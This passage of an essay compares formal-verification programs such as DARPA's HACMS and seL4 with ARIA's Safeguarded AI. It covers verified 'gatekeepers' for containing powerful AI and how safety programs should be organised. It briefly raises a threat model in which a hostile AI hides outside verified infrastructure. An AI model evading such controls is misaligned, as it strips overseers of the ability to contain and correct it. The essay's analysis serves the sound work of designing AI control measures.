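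The defense systems also changed little. The seL4 researchers proved properties of particular versions of their kernel, and the helicopter's software did not change in flight. AI developers replace their models often, and a widely used model changes the world its training data came from. Dalrymple and colleagues say designers should assume that conditions will drift away from those in the training data.

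Another difference is who can inspect the system. Boeing had physical access to the helicopter and had its source code. As Dickson points out, someone who uses an AI over the internet can't tell whether the model that answers is the one in the proof. A hidden change to a chip would be hard to find even in person. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats the match between the verified model and the real system as part of the quality of any formal evidence. Engineers have partial remedies, such as cryptographic methods for showing which program a computer is running, but these add hardware and software that somebody has to trust.

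The most ambitious proposals also need nearly everyone to adopt them. Tegmark and Omohundro want global standards under which powerful chips run only programs that carry proofs. Omohundro concedes that a hostile AI might hide outside any verified infrastructure, and he expects the years before such infrastructure is universal to be the most dangerous. The Orange Book is a discouraging precedent because the Defense Department wrote the standard but didn't make its own offices buy the most secure systems.

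### ARIA changes course

The Hertz Foundation's *Kathleen Fisher, PhD* lists Fisher as a DARPA program manager from 2011 to 2014, so she left before the Little Bird flew with seL4. She returned in October 2021 as deputy director of the Information Innovation Office and later became its director. ARIA's announcement of her appointment as chief executive dated the attack on the crewed helicopter to 2014, but the engineers place it in February 2017. Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* (2025) predicted that the choice would raise questions about a shift toward defense research.

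ARIA's Safeguarded AI program began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. It originally set out to show that AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025, ARIA announced that it had abandoned a competition to fund specialized AI for the program. General models were improving so fast that Dalrymple expected them to acquire most of the needed skills anyway. Fisher's predecessor, Ilan Gur, approved that decision before she arrived.

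The £18 million set aside for specialized AI went to open-source tools for modeling and proof. Ammann, who has since taken over the program, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and she cites HACMS as evidence that verified components can survive sustained attack. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

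ARIA has moved from containing powerful AI toward using AI to protect other systems, where defense programs have the strongest record. This is sensible, but a better firewall does little about a dangerous model that its owner has deliberately connected to the internet.

### Running such a program

HACMS is the best model for organizing this work, partly because its attackers were not the people who built the system. They had full access before the work began and after every phase, and their early success showed what needed fixing. They were not fully independent, however, because the same program paid them and they also helped the builders. With a frontier AI model, full access also gives more people a chance to steal it. Both problems seem manageable, and the alternative is to let builders evaluate their own systems. A safety program should also pay some attackers to look for harmful behavior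 that the specification permits. Amorim and colleagues did this for drones when they found valid commands that could cause a crash.

Using a real platform from the start makes researchers deal with practical constraints. The Little Bird had old code, commercial drivers and an unverified flight computer, so the HACMS teams had to find a method that could work around all three. ANSR, by contrast, began in simulation and put off combining flight with uncertain perception. But a real platform can go out of date, and a four-year program tied to one AI model would probably end up proving something about a model nobody uses anymore. It would be better to choose a platform that lasts, such as a grid controller, and let the AI inside it change.

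A cheap, open platform alongside the real one lets more researchers take part, as the quadcopter did in HACMS. An AI model with public weights could play the same role. But a stand-in may lack the feature that matters most. The quadcopter, unlike the Little Bird, got entirely new flight software, and a small open model may never show the behavior that makes a more capable model dangerous.

The teams behind seL4 and CompCert succeeded by designing their code to be verified, and Omohundro recommends the same for AI infrastructure. This advice matters less for ordinary software now that Claude has proved that parts of existing libraries won't crash, but it still matters for deeper properties. Nobody knows how to design AI models this way without giving up much of what makes them useful. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but argues that building it instead of generally capable AI would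 be uncompetitive.

HACMS is a poor model for finding a customer. According to Fisher, the researchers began working with other vehicles and transition partners in the final phase, although Boeing's engineers were already applying the tools to the Little Bird. Congress later ordered the Defense Department to study the program's methods, which falls well short of buying them. If a program names an adopter at the start, someone has a reason to budget for the result. But the adopter may steer the research toward what it already wants, and a funder like DARPA exists partly to pay for things that no customer has asked for yet. One compromise is to leave the basic tools open and require an adopter only for each application. ARIA's plan has open tools and separate applications, but how verified results will reach working systems is still on Ammann's list of the program's unanswered questions.
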